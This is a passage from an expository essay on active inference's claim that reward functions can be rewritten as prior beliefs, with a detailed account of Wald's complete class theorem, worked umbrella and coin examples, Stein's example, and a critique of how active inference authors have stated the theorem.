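# The complete class theorem and the claim that any reward function can be recast as prior beliefs

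## What does active inference mean by saying that rewards are prior beliefs?

Active inference is a theory of perception and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed since the late 2000s. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of the world, and perception and action both serve to make its observations fit that model. A goal is an outcome the agent expects, so wanting something amounts to giving it high prior probability, whereas in economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward) a goal is an outcome with a high score. Proponents often add that translating rewards into prior beliefs loses nothing, because every reward function has an equivalent set of prior beliefs. They cite the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s,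 and a formula that sets utility equal to the logarithm of a probability.

Suppose a thirsty animal walks to a waterhole. In terms of reward, the animal values water highly and walks there because that action has the highest expected reward. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* models thirst in a similar way, using simulated mice, some short of water, salt or both, that can drink fresh water, drink salt water or do nothing. In terms of active inference, the animal expects to be hydrated. Its dry mouth conflicts with that expectation, and it removes the conflict by walking to the water and drinking. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) describes hunger and thirst in this second way, with organisms acting to fulfil prior expectations that encode what evolution has made valuable to them. An onlooker could not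 tell which description applies, because the animal behaves the same way under both.

"Expects" here means holding an expectation too firmly for evidence to shift it. Ordinary expectations do shift, as when someone who expects rain sees a clear sky and changes her mind. The thirsty animal has good evidence that it is dehydrated, and if its expectation of being hydrated were of the ordinary kind, it would conclude that it was wrong and stay where it was. Because the expectation stays fixed, the animal can only bring the evidence into line with it by changing the world. *Consciousness in active inference* applies this to the quantities an organism must keep within bounds to stay alive, such as body temperature and blood pH. The organism has "prior preferences" about them, which are probability distributions (not single set points) over the states it expects to be in.

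### The quantities involved

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world, *s*, and the observations, *o*, that they cause. It has two factors:

$$P(o, s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

P(s) is the prior, the probability of each state of the world before the data come in. P(o | s) is the probability of each observation in each state. Suppose the waterhole is out of sight and may be full or dry, and the animal gives each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. Birds circle over a full waterhole with probability 0.8 and over a dry one with probability 0.2. When the animal sees birds, Bayes' rule raises its probability that the waterhole is full from 0.5 to 0.8, and active inference treats this updating as perception.

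The surprise of an observation is its negative log probability, −ln P(o), measured in nats. An event that is certain has a surprise of zero, one with probability 0.9 a surprise of 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 a surprise of 2.30. Surprise here depends on the model and is not the feeling of being startled. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2011) gives the example of a fish out of water. Being a fish determines which states are probable for it, and being on dry land is not one of them. Calculating the surprise of an observation requires summing over every hidden state that might have caused it, which is infeasible in all but small models. Active inference agents therefore minimise an upper bound on surprise, called the variational free energy.

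The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the animal walks to the waterhole and finds it full, its probability of "full" moves from 0.8 to 1, a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If it finds the waterhole dry, the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Before setting off, the animal can calculate the expected information gain of the walk by weighting each divergence by the probability of that outcome, which gives 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50.

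What the animal wants goes into a further distribution, the preference distribution p\*(o), which gives high probability to wanted outcomes. Let it give 0.9 to a wet mouth and 0.1 to a dry one. With that in place one can write down the expected free energy of an action *a*, the quantity that these agents minimise when they plan. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a review of how active inference relates to older theories of decision, give it in this form:

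$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\, D_{KL}\big[q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,q(s \mid a)\big]$$

Here q is what the agent predicts if it takes the action. The first expectation is the expected log preference, also called pragmatic value. The second is the expected information gain, or epistemic value. Both carry a minus sign, so good actions have a low G.

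Walking to the waterhole gives a 0.8 chance of a drink, so its expected log preference is 0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1, or −0.54. The information gain is 0.50, so G is 0.04. If resting in the shade leaves the mouth wet with probability 0.1 and the animal learns nothing about the waterhole, the expected log preference is −2.08 and G is 2.08. The animal walks because walking has the lower G. Expected log preference alone would have led to the same choice here, but in other cases the information term reverses the ranking.

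Sweeney and colleagues also rearrange the same quantity into the KL divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes plus "ambiguity", the uncertainty about observations that remains when the hidden state is known. Active inference researchers call the divergence "risk", but Wald's theorem uses that word in its different, statistical sense, so "divergence from preferences" is a safer name.

### From doubts about reward to a preference distribution

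The idea started as a challenge to reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) questioned whether an account of adaptive behaviour needs reward, and set out to solve the standard mountain-car problem without it. In this problem, a car has to park on a hill too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. For 16 trials, a simulated agent rode passively through an environment whose forces carried the car to the goal, and it learned to expect that kind of motion. Friston and colleagues then removed those forces and let the agent act. It drove to fulfil its expectations, reversing up the opposite slope and then climbing to the parking place.

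As the researchers lowered the precision of the expectation, making it less firm, the car first became overcautious and rocked back and forth for longer than it needed to, then dithered at the bottom of the valley, and finally could no longer overcome gravity. So expectation serves as motivation in this scheme. It is less clear that reward has gone, because the researchers had tuned the training environment to match a distribution over desired states, centred on the parking place, and they granted that this setting contains an implicit cost function.

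They also answered friends who kept objecting that an agent which avoids surprise should find a dark room and stay there. They replied that the agent can do so for a while, but it will eventually become dehydrated or low on blood sugar, and those states are surprising for a creature of its kind.

Friston and Ao then asked whether reward is necessary to explain adaptive behaviour. They took a harder case, in which the agent knows only which states are attractive and which are costly, and has to find its own way to the attractive ones. They concluded that a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, amounts to a belief about how one state follows another.

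A year later Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, identified value with log evidence, the log probability of the agent's observations under its own model. The section "Bayes-optimal control without cost functions" removes the cost function in two ways. The first takes the policy that is optimal for a given reward function and writes the transitions it would produce into the agent's prior. An agent that acts to make its observations probable under that prior does exactly what the optimal policy would have done. This is valid, but the reward function is still needed to find the policy that defines the prior. The second places the goal in a prior over the final state. In the mountain-car example, the agent believes that it will end up at the parking place with zero velocity, and infers which accelerations would get it there.

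*The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) introduced an explicit definition of utility as the log of a final state's prior probability. Since no probability exceeds one, no utility exceeds zero. The agent believes that it will choose policies which minimise the KL divergence between the final states it can reach and the final states it desires. This divergence splits into expected utility and a bonus for keeping many final states open. In the present-day formula, the bonus is for information about hidden states, and the goal is expressed as a preference distribution over observations, which Sweeney and colleagues treat as fixed in advance and separate from the generative model. At different times, "prior belief" has therefore meant a belief about transitions, about final states and about observations, and an argument made for one of these does not automatically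 apply to the others.

### Why proponents want the translation

The main attraction is that a single objective covers perception and action. An agent that maximises reward needs one principle for working out what the world is like and another for deciding what to do. Friston and colleagues argued in 2012 that if goals are beliefs, both mean minimising the same bound on surprise. *Active inference and learning* extends the point to learning. Having a single objective also helps with curiosity, because expected free energy measures preferences and information in nats and can add them directly, whereas many reinforcement learning methods need a hand-tuned exploration bonus. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) emphasise this advantage in *Active inference*, a comparison of the two approaches, though they concede that the precision of the agent's priors plays a role similar to the tuning parameter's.

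Proponents also hold that explanations by reward are circular. Sajid and colleagues give the example of a trip to a café: a person goes out for coffee because coffee is rewarding, and we know that coffee is rewarding because the person goes out for it. The same objection could be made to explanations by expectation. The 2012 paper answers that prior beliefs have a history, because higher levels of the brain's model constrain lower ones and natural selection shapes the whole. This explains where the priors come from, but selection could have shaped reward functions just as well, so on its own it gives little reason to prefer one vocabulary over the other.

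A more technical argument is that priors can describe behaviour that value functions cannot. An agent following a value function over states always moves to states of higher value, so it can't move in a loop, as parts of walking and handwriting require. But an agent can have a prior belief that it will move in a loop. In 2012, Friston and colleagues took this as a sign that active inference is the more general framework, with reward-based control as a special case. On this view, every optimal policy can be expressed as prior beliefs, but some prior beliefs have no equivalent value function.

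### Two claims that need separate assessment

These are reasons for wanting the translation, but they don't establish that it is always possible. On that question, the literature tends to treat two largely unrelated claims as one.

The complete class theorem, which is claimed to guarantee a prior for any reward function, supplies a prior paired with a cost function. The 2012 paper describes the replacement of cost functions by priors as "related to the complete class theorem". In its short version of the theorem, any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule beats in every situation) is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. The pair need not be unique, since different combinations can yield the same decisions, and the paper resolves the ambiguity by putting everything into the prior. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) makes the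 separate claim that in theory one can rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm as an active inference algorithm, provided that it conforms to the descriptive assumptions of active inference.

The other claim is that utility *is* the log prior probability of outcomes, u(o) = ln p\*(o). This identity needs no theorem. Friston and colleagues introduced their version by definition in 2013, and Sweeney and colleagues recover a utility function from the preference distribution in the same way. Sajid and colleagues say that a reward function can be read as a log preference, or the reverse, so in one sense the contrast between the two frameworks is false. They also warn that making outcomes match a distribution is a different aim from maximising reward.

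The complete class theorem needs a proof and applies only where its conditions hold. The log-probability identity is a definition, so it cannot be false, but it fails if it changes the choices the agent would make under the original reward. The two also concern different distributions. Wald's prior is over states of the world, such as whether the waterhole is full or dry. The identity needs a distribution over outcomes, such as a wet or dry mouth. An animal can be certain that the waterhole is dry and still want water just as much.

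## What does Wald's complete class theorem prove?

Wald's theorem is about choosing actions without knowing the state of the world. A statistician sees some data, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends on both the action and the true state. Usually no rule for choosing actions from data does best in every state, so Wald looked for the rules that one can safely discard. He proved that, under certain conditions, every rule worth keeping has the lowest expected loss under some prior over states, so a Bayesian with that prior could have chosen it.

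Wald introduced loss and risk in a general form in 1939, and by 1945 he had worked out the connection with game theory. The statistician Erich Lehmann then introduced the idea of a complete class and found one for a particular family of hypothesis tests. General results soon followed. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that for any rule outside a certain class, some rule inside it has no higher risk in any state. Wald (1950), in the book *Statistical Decision Functions*, presents the mature theory and the definitions used below.

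### Loss, risk and an umbrella

Suppose someone leaving home has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. There are two states, rain and dry. The loss function L(θ, a) gives the loss from action *a* in state θ. The loss is 4 for going without an umbrella in the rain, 1 for carrying one in the dry, and 0 otherwise. Before deciding, the person sees a forecast, which is right 80% of the time in either state.

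A decision rule δ is a mapping from what is observed to what is done. The forecast has two possible values and there are two actions, so there are four rules: always carry, never carry, follow the forecast, and do the opposite of the forecast. The risk function of a rule is its expected loss in each state:

$$R(\theta, \delta) = \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\, L(\theta, \delta(x))$$

Suppose it's going to rain and the person follows the forecast. The forecast is right with probability 0.8, which gives a loss of 0, and wrong with probability 0.2, in which case the person goes without an umbrella and the loss is 4. The risk in rain is therefore 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. In dry weather, the loss from a wrong forecast is only 1, so the risk is 0.2. The same arithmetic gives the risks in the other rows of the table. The last column averages the two risks for a person who gives rain a prior probability of *p*.

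| Rule | Risk in rain | Risk in the dry | Expected loss under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Never carry | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| Follow the forecast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6p |
| Do the opposite | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 2.4p |

The risk columns depend only on the loss function and the reliability of the forecast, not on a prior. Wald treats the loss function as "a datum of the problem", which whoever poses the problem has to supply. In one of his examples, an inspector accepts or rejects a batch of manufactured goods, and the loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true proportion of defective items and some tolerable level. The inspector has to specify that level and how steeply the loss rises before there is a decision problem to solve.

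### Which rules can be discarded?

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite, since its risk is a quarter as large in both states. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Always carrying, never carrying and following the forecast are all admissible. Of the three, always carrying has the lowest risk in one state and never carrying has the lowest in the other, while following the forecast has a lower risk than each of them in the state where that rule does worse.

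Admissibility is a weak recommendation. Never carrying an umbrella is admissible however wet the climate, because no other rule has zero loss when it stays dry. But some rules that look reasonable are inadmissible. In one of Wald's examples, a statistician takes nine measurements, normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and has to decide whether the mean is negative. She could use the sign of the average or the sign of the median. If the true mean is 0.5, Wald's formulas give an error rate of 6.7% for the average and 11% for the median. The average's risk is no higher than the median's for any true mean, so a statistician who cares only about this loss has no reason to use the median.

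A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. The class of all rules is trivially complete, so the goal is to find a small one. A complete class must contain every admissible rule, because no rule dominates an admissible one. So if the admissible rules form a complete class, it is the smallest possible.

Some decision problems have no admissible rules. Duanmu and Roy (2016) give an example in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. It has a single state, the available actions are the numbers greater than 0 and up to 1, and the loss equals the number chosen. Halving any choice gives a smaller loss, so every rule is dominated and none is admissible. Wald's conditions partly serve to exclude problems like this one, where better and better rules approach a limit that isn't available.

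### Bayes-optimal rules

Given a prior π over states, the Bayes risk of a rule is its risk averaged over the states:

$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, R(\theta, \delta)$$

A rule is Bayes-optimal for π if no other rule has a lower Bayes risk. The last column of the table gives the Bayes risks for the umbrella problem. Following the forecast is at least as good as always carrying when 0.2 + 0.6p ≤ 1 − p, or p ≤ 1/2. It is at least as good as never carrying when 0.2 + 0.6p ≤ 4p, or p ≥ 1/17. So following the forecast is Bayes-optimal for any prior probability of rain from 1/17 to 1/2. Always carrying is best above 1/2, and never carrying is best below 1/17. Doing the opposite of the forecast has four times the Bayes risk of following it at every value of p, so it is not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

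Bayes' rule gives the same range. Carrying is worthwhile when the probability of rain exceeds 1/5, because the expected loss from not carrying (4 times the probability of rain) is then greater than the expected loss from carrying (1 times the probability of dry). With a prior of 0.3, a forecast of rain raises the probability to 0.63 and a forecast of dry lowers it to 0.10. These fall on opposite sides of 1/5, so the person should follow the forecast. The range ends at a prior of 1/17, where a forecast of rain raises the probability only to 1/5, and at a prior of 1/2, where a forecast of dry lowers it only to 1/5.

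### The theorem for finitely many states

Suppose the loss function is fixed, there are finitely many states, every loss is finite, and rules may randomise. Then **every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior over states**. In symbols, if δ is admissible, there is a prior π such that r(π, δ) ≤ r(π, δ′) for every rule δ′.

As a partial converse, any rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior giving positive probability to every state is admissible. If another rule dominated it, that rule would have lower risk in at least one state and higher risk in none. Because every state has positive probability, the dominating rule would also have lower Bayes risk, which contradicts the first rule's Bayes-optimality.

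Wald proves that when there are finitely many states and actions, the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class. For two states, he relates this to an earlier result of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They had studied tests that choose between two hypotheses according to whether the ratio of the data's probabilities under them exceeds a threshold, and had shown that such tests are admissible when the threshold is positive and finite. Wald's theorem is a kind of converse, in that every admissible test must have this form. A forecast of rain is four times as probable when it rains as when it stays dry, and a forecast of dry weather is a quarter as probable. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold will follow the forecast if the threshold is between 1/4 and 4, always carry one if it is lower, and never carry one if it is higher, but no threshold will make them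 do the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

The theorem establishes that a suitable prior exists, but not that anyone holds it. Someone who follows forecasts out of habit, and has never thought about how often it rains, behaves optimally for a prior of 0.3, but also for a prior of 0.1 or 0.45. Wald himself thought that in many statistical problems we can't assume a prior distribution exists, and that when one does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He discussed Bayes-optimal rules mainly because they appear in the complete class results.

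### Proof with a separating hyperplane

We can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in each state. The four umbrella rules are the points (0, 1), (4, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (3.2, 0.8), with risk in rain on the horizontal axis and risk in the dry on the vertical axis. Choosing between two rules at random gives, in each state, the average of their risks weighted by the probability of choosing each, so varying the probabilities fills in the line between the two points. The rules and all their possible mixtures form a convex set, S, which here is a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners.

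Lower risks are better, so the admissible rules lie on the lower left edge. This edge runs from always carrying at (0, 1), through following the forecast at (0.8, 0.2), to never carrying at (4, 0). Doing the opposite of the forecast is at the far corner.

For a fixed prior, all points with the same Bayes risk lie on a straight line, π(rain) x + π(dry) y = *c*, and a smaller *c* moves the line down and to the left. Sliding the line in that direction until it only just touches S gives the Bayes-optimal rule. The proof reverses this procedure, going from an admissible point to a line that touches S there.

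Let r⁰ be the risk point of an admissible rule in a problem with *k* states, and let Q be the set of all points that are lower than r⁰ in every coordinate. No point of S lies in Q, because the corresponding rule would dominate the admissible one. S and Q are both convex and have no point in common, so by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a flat surface with S on one side and Q on the other. (With two states the surface is a line.) That is, there are weights w₁, …, w_k, not all zero, and a constant *c* such that

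$$\sum_i w_i s_i \ge c \;\text{ for every } s \in S, \qquad \sum_i w_i q_i \le c \;\text{ for every } q \in Q$$

None of the weights can be negative. If w₁ were negative, one could take a point in Q and push its first coordinate towards minus infinity. The point would stay in Q, but its weighted sum would grow without limit and eventually exceed *c*. Since the weights are non-negative and not all zero, dividing them by their total gives numbers that add up to one, and these are the prior. (Divide *c* by the same total.)

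The last step is to show that the rule is optimal for this prior. The point r⁰ belongs to S, so its weighted sum is at least *c*. It also lies on the boundary of Q, so its weighted sum is at most *c*. Its weighted sum is therefore exactly *c*, the lowest of any point in S, so the rule minimises Bayes risk.

In the umbrella problem, the slope of the line gives the prior. The edge from always carrying to following the forecast has a slope of −1, so the probability of rain is 1/2. The edge from following the forecast to never carrying has a slope of −1/16, so the probability of rain is 1/17. A line that touches the parallelogram only at the corner between these edges can have any slope between −1 and −1/16, so following the forecast is optimal for every probability of rain between 1/17 and 1/2. A point in the middle of an edge fits only one prior. For example, tossing a coin to choose between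 always carrying and following the forecast gives risks of (0.4, 0.6). This is optimal only when p = 1/2, where it ties with the two rules it mixes.

The proof needs randomised rules because without them S might not be convex. For example, if the person has no forecast and can also wear a thin raincoat, with a loss of 2.2 in rain and 0.6 in the dry, neither carrying an umbrella nor going without dominates the raincoat. But the raincoat isn't optimal under any prior, because it beats the umbrella only when p is below 0.15 and beats going without only when p is above 0.25. Allowing randomised rules removes the problem, because tossing a fair coin between the umbrella and nothing has risks of (2, 0.5), which dominates the raincoat.

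### Wald's route through game theory

In his own proof, Wald treats the decision problem as a game in which Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the rule. He admitted that we can hardly suppose Nature wants the experimenter to lose, but he needed the mathematics of such games.

The argument starts with a rule that is Bayes-optimal for no prior. In each state, we subtract that rule's risk from all the losses, so that the rule has zero risk in every state. The minimax rule of this altered problem is the one with the lowest worst-case risk. Its worst-case risk can't be above zero, because the original rule already guarantees zero, so it is at least as good as the original rule in every state. Wald had also shown that under his conditions a minimax rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. It is Bayes-optimal for that prior in the original problem too, because subtracting the same amount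 from every action's loss in a given state doesn't change which rules are Bayes-optimal. The original rule is not Bayes-optimal for any prior, so the two rules must differ in risk in at least one state, and the minimax rule has the lower risk wherever they differ.

When the starting rule is to do the opposite of the forecast, this procedure produces a mixture that follows the forecast with probability 0.47 and never carries with probability 0.53. The mixture's risks are about 2.49 in rain and 0.09 in the dry, each 0.71 lower than the starting rule's. Always following the forecast lowers the risk by more in rain (2.4) but by less in the dry (0.6), and the minimax rule makes the smaller of the two improvements as large as possible. Completeness requires a replacement for a bad rule, which Wald's argument finds, whereas the hyperplane argument finds a prior for a rule that is already good.

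### Priors that exclude a state

The partial converse required a prior with positive probability on every state because a rule that is Bayes-optimal under other priors can be inadmissible. Suppose the person can also carry two umbrellas, at a loss of 0 in rain and 2 in the dry. Carrying one umbrella dominates carrying two, but if the person is certain of rain, both have an expected loss of zero, so both are Bayes-optimal. The class of all Bayes-optimal rules is therefore larger than it needs to be.

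One remedy is to break ties with a second prior. If rain is certain, taking one umbrella and taking two are tied. A second prior, under which the day is dry, breaks the tie in favor of one umbrella. Statisticians call a rule built this way stepwise Bayes. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, examined exactly which rules remain when there are finitely many states and decisions. Li and Meeden (1994), in *A minimal complete class theorem for decision problems*, used stepwise Bayes rules to treat the case of finitely many states.

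For the theorem, active inference authors cite Brown (1981), *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, which applies the same idea to problems where there can be infinitely many states but only finitely many possible observations. Brown's theorem covers most estimation problems of this kind. It describes a complete class using an algorithm that, at each step, constructs the Bayes-optimal rules for a modified version of the original problem. If the loss function is strictly convex, as squared error is, this is the smallest possible complete class.

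A coin example shows why a single prior may not be enough. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice and estimates its probability of heads, θ, by the proportion of heads observed (0, 1/2 or 1), with squared error as the loss. For these estimates to be optimal under a prior, the best estimate after two tails must be exactly 0. If the prior gave any probability to coins that can land either way, some of that probability would remain after two tails, and the best estimate would be above 0. So the prior can include only two-headed and two-tailed coins. But under that prior one head and one tail can never occur, so estimating 5 after that result would give the same expected loss as estimating 1/2.

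The stepwise construction deals with this by adding a second step. The prior on two-headed and two-tailed coins settles the estimates after two tails and after two heads. The modified problem then contains only the remaining observation, one head and one tail, and any prior symmetric around 1/2 on the coins in between gives an estimate of 1/2. The pattern is similar for longer series of tosses. Skibinsky and Rukhin's *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* cites a 1971 result by Johnson that, under squared error, every admissible estimate is 0 up to some number of heads, is 1 from some higher number onwards, and comes from averaging over a prior in between.

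Even with finite data, the short version of the theorem ("every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior") can be true but uninformative. The proportion of heads is Bayes-optimal for a prior that rules out every coin that can land either way, and an absurd alternative is also Bayes-optimal for that prior.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states and unlimited data values, an admissible rule may not be Bayes-optimal under any prior. The standard example is a single measurement *x* of an unknown quantity θ, which can be any real number. The measurement error is normal with variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The obvious rule is to report *x*. Its risk is 1 for every θ, and as Duanmu and Roy note, it is admissible but not Bayes-optimal.

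To see that it has no prior, let φ be the normal density of the error and let m(x) be the overall probability density of the measurement when θ is drawn from a prior π. Differentiating m(x) = ∫ φ(x − θ) π(dθ) gives

$$m'(x) = \int (\theta - x)\,\varphi(x-\theta)\,\pi(d\theta) = m(x)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] - x\big)$$

Under squared error, the optimal estimate is the posterior mean, E[*θ* | *x*], which by this equation is *x* + *m*′(*x*)/*m*(*x*). It equals *x* for every *x* only if *m*′ is zero everywhere, which would make *m* constant. But a constant density over the whole real line can't integrate to one, so no prior makes it optimal to report *x* for every *x*.

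Some priors come close to making x the optimal estimate. If θ is normal with mean 0 and variance K, the optimal estimate is Kx/(K + 1) and its Bayes risk is K/(K + 1). For K = 9, the estimate is 0.9x and its Bayes risk is 0.9, compared with 1 for reporting x. For K = 99, the estimate is 0.99x and its Bayes risk is 0.99. As K grows, the optimal estimate approaches x and its advantage over x shrinks to zero. Reporting x is therefore a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, though it is not one itself. Wald called a rule a "Bayes solution in the wide sense" if its excess Bayes risk over the optimal rule goes to zero along some sequence of priors. He proved that, under very general conditions, these rules form a complete class among the rules with bounded risk.

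The same sequence of priors shows that *x* is admissible, by an argument known as Blyth's method. If some rule dominated *x*, its risk would be below 1 by at least some margin ε on some interval of values of θ, because risk functions in this problem are continuous. For large K, the normal prior gives that interval a probability proportional to 1/√K, so the dominating rule would beat *x* in Bayes risk by at least a fixed multiple of 1/√K. But even the optimal rule beats *x* by only 1/(K + 1), which is smaller than that multiple when K is large enough. This contradiction shows that no rule dominates *x*.

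Another way to keep the link with Bayes is to relax the definition of a prior. An improper prior assigns weights to states whose total is infinite, so they aren't probabilities. The flat prior, for example, gives every real number the same weight. One can still apply Bayes' rule to it, and the posterior after measuring *x* is an ordinary normal distribution centred on *x*, so the optimal estimate is *x*. Duanmu and Roy credit this observation to Jerome Sacks, who then asked when limits of Bayes-optimal rules are optimal for some improper prior. He and later authors proved that for many standard families of distributions, with suitable loss functions, every admissible estimator is optimal for some improper prior.

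### Stein's example

The converse fails for improper priors, and it fails for a very ordinary rule. Suppose that there are *d* unrelated quantities to estimate, with one measurement of each and the same normal error as before, and that the loss is the total squared error. The flat prior again recommends reporting the measurements as they are, at a risk of *d*. In 1955 Charles Stein discovered that for three or more quantities this rule is inadmissible. A rule that dominates it, the James–Stein estimator, shrinks all the measurements towards zero by a common factor:

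$$\hat\theta = \left(1 - \frac{d-2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right) x$$

When all the true values are zero, its risk is 2, regardless of the number of quantities. With ten quantities, reporting the measurements has a risk of 10. The advantage shrinks as the true values move away from zero, but it never disappears.

Blyth's method gives an idea of why the number of quantities matters. With *d* quantities, the most that any rule can gain over the raw measurements under the normal prior is d/(K + 1). The probability that this prior gives to a fixed region falls in proportion to K to the power −d/2. With one quantity, the region's probability shrinks more slowly than the possible gain, and this produced the contradiction. With three it shrinks faster, so there is no contradiction and room for a dominating rule. (With two, both shrink at the same rate, and it takes a more careful choice of priors to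 show that the raw measurements are still admissible.)

*Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility* (Johnstone, 2019) reviews how Brown showed that this is a general phenomenon in three or more dimensions for invariant estimators, which shift by the same amount as the data. Brown also found that the raw measurements are admissible in exactly those dimensions where a randomly diffusing particle keeps returning close to its starting point, which happens in one and two dimensions but not in three.

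Wald pointed out that a Bayes-optimal rule under a proper prior must be admissible if risk functions are continuous and the prior gives positive probability to every open region of states. As in the finite case, a rule that dominated it would have a lower Bayes risk. This argument fails for a flat prior, which is improper, because the total risk of the raw measurements is then infinite, so a rule that does better in some states needn't have a lower total.

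### Conditions that restore the theorem

The finite result also holds for infinitely many states if they form a compact set, such as a closed interval, and risks vary continuously from one state to the next. Duanmu and Roy prove that in this case a rule is Bayes-optimal if and only if no other rule beats it by some fixed margin in every state. For example, if θ is known to lie between −10 and 10, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some proper prior. Reporting *x* is no longer admissible, because it is better to replace a measurement of 12 with 10. Wald's original conditions were similar but stronger, and Duanmu and Roy note that the ordinary problem of estimating a normal mean under squared error doesn't satisfy them.

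Duanmu and Roy avoid such conditions in their main result by enlarging the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number) and infinitely large numbers while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic. A prior can then be normal with an infinitely large variance K. Its total probability is one, so it isn't improper, and the advantage of the optimal rule over reporting *x* is 1/(K + 1), which is infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy show that a rule with finite risk has a Bayes risk within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible one, for some prior in the enlarged number system, if and only if no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state.

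That test is still slightly too weak. In Stein's problem, the raw measurements are inadmissible but pass it, because no rule beats them by a fixed margin in every state. A sequel, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), proves that a rule is admissible exactly when there is a nonstandard prior that gives each state some positive probability, possibly infinitesimal, and under which no ordinary rule has a lower Bayes risk, even by an infinitesimal amount. The raw measurements fail this stricter test in three dimensions, because the James–Stein estimator has a lower risk in every state. The stricter test also rules out taking a second umbrella. If the probability of a dry day is an infinitesimal ε, one umbrella has an expected loss of ε and two have an expected loss of 2ε.

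## Does the theorem let us replace a reward function with a prior?

Wald's theorem doesn't turn reward functions into priors. Under the theorem, if a rule is admissible for a given loss function (a reward function with the sign reversed), then some prior makes the rule optimal for that same loss function, so the loss function remains part of the problem. Proponents of active inference have published at least three versions of the theorem, which differ in what one may choose and what one has to take as given.

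### Three versions of the theorem

In 2012, Friston and colleagues wrote that any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for "at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function". They credit a French textbook by the statistician Christian Robert, whose graduate-level book *The Bayesian Choice* (2001) covers complete class theorems in English. If we can choose both the prior and the cost function, their statement is true of every rule, admissible or not, because all rules have the same expected cost under a constant cost function.

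Less artificial cost functions also work. Doing the opposite of the forecast is never optimal for someone who loses 4 by going without an umbrella in the rain and 1 by carrying one in the dry. But if she enjoys both and gains 4 and 1 instead, doing the opposite is optimal for any prior probability of rain from 1/17 to 1/2, the same range in which following the forecast was optimal before. So if we can choose the cost function, we learn very little about a rule by finding a prior and a cost function that fit it.

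A rule is admissible only relative to some cost function, so a more charitable reading is that the pair contains that same cost function. The statement is then Wald's theorem, at least for finitely many states. But on this reading the cost function is fixed, and the theorem gives no way to exchange it for a prior.

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, gave a version closer to Wald's, in which the cost function comes first and the beliefs have to fit it. They wrote that for "any pair of admissible decision rules and cost functions", some generative model with prior beliefs makes the decisions Bayes-optimal. They leave out the conditions on the problem. Without those conditions there may be no suitable prior, for example when an unbounded quantity is measured only once. They also let the whole generative model vary, whereas Wald fixes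 the probabilities of the data in each state and varies only the prior.

Isomura and colleagues then draw the corollary that any neural network which minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing variational Bayesian inference. This goes beyond Wald's theorem, whose Bayes-optimal rules minimise expected cost under a prior, not variational free energy. They recognise that the theorem leaves the form of the generative model open, and they use a separate calculation to establish the correspondence with variational inference for their own class of networks.

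The third version drops admissibility and claims that, for any reward function and any choices, some prior beliefs make those choices Bayes-optimal. Wei (2024) offers this as "one reading" of the theorem in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. The claim is false, and the rule of doing the opposite of the forecast is a counterexample.

The statement still fails if "prior beliefs" include beliefs about the forecast, which goes beyond Wald's theorem. Such beliefs can justify some odd choices, since someone who thinks that forecasts are right only 20% of the time ought to act as if the opposite had been forecast. But no beliefs can justify carrying a broken umbrella if doing so has a loss of 5 in the rain and 1 in the dry, while carrying nothing has losses of 4 and 0. Whatever the person believes about the weather or the forecast, the broken umbrella's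 expected loss is exactly 1 higher. Wei's results don't depend on the statement, since he says only that the theorem might have led one to anticipate his conclusion.

### What a prior can absorb

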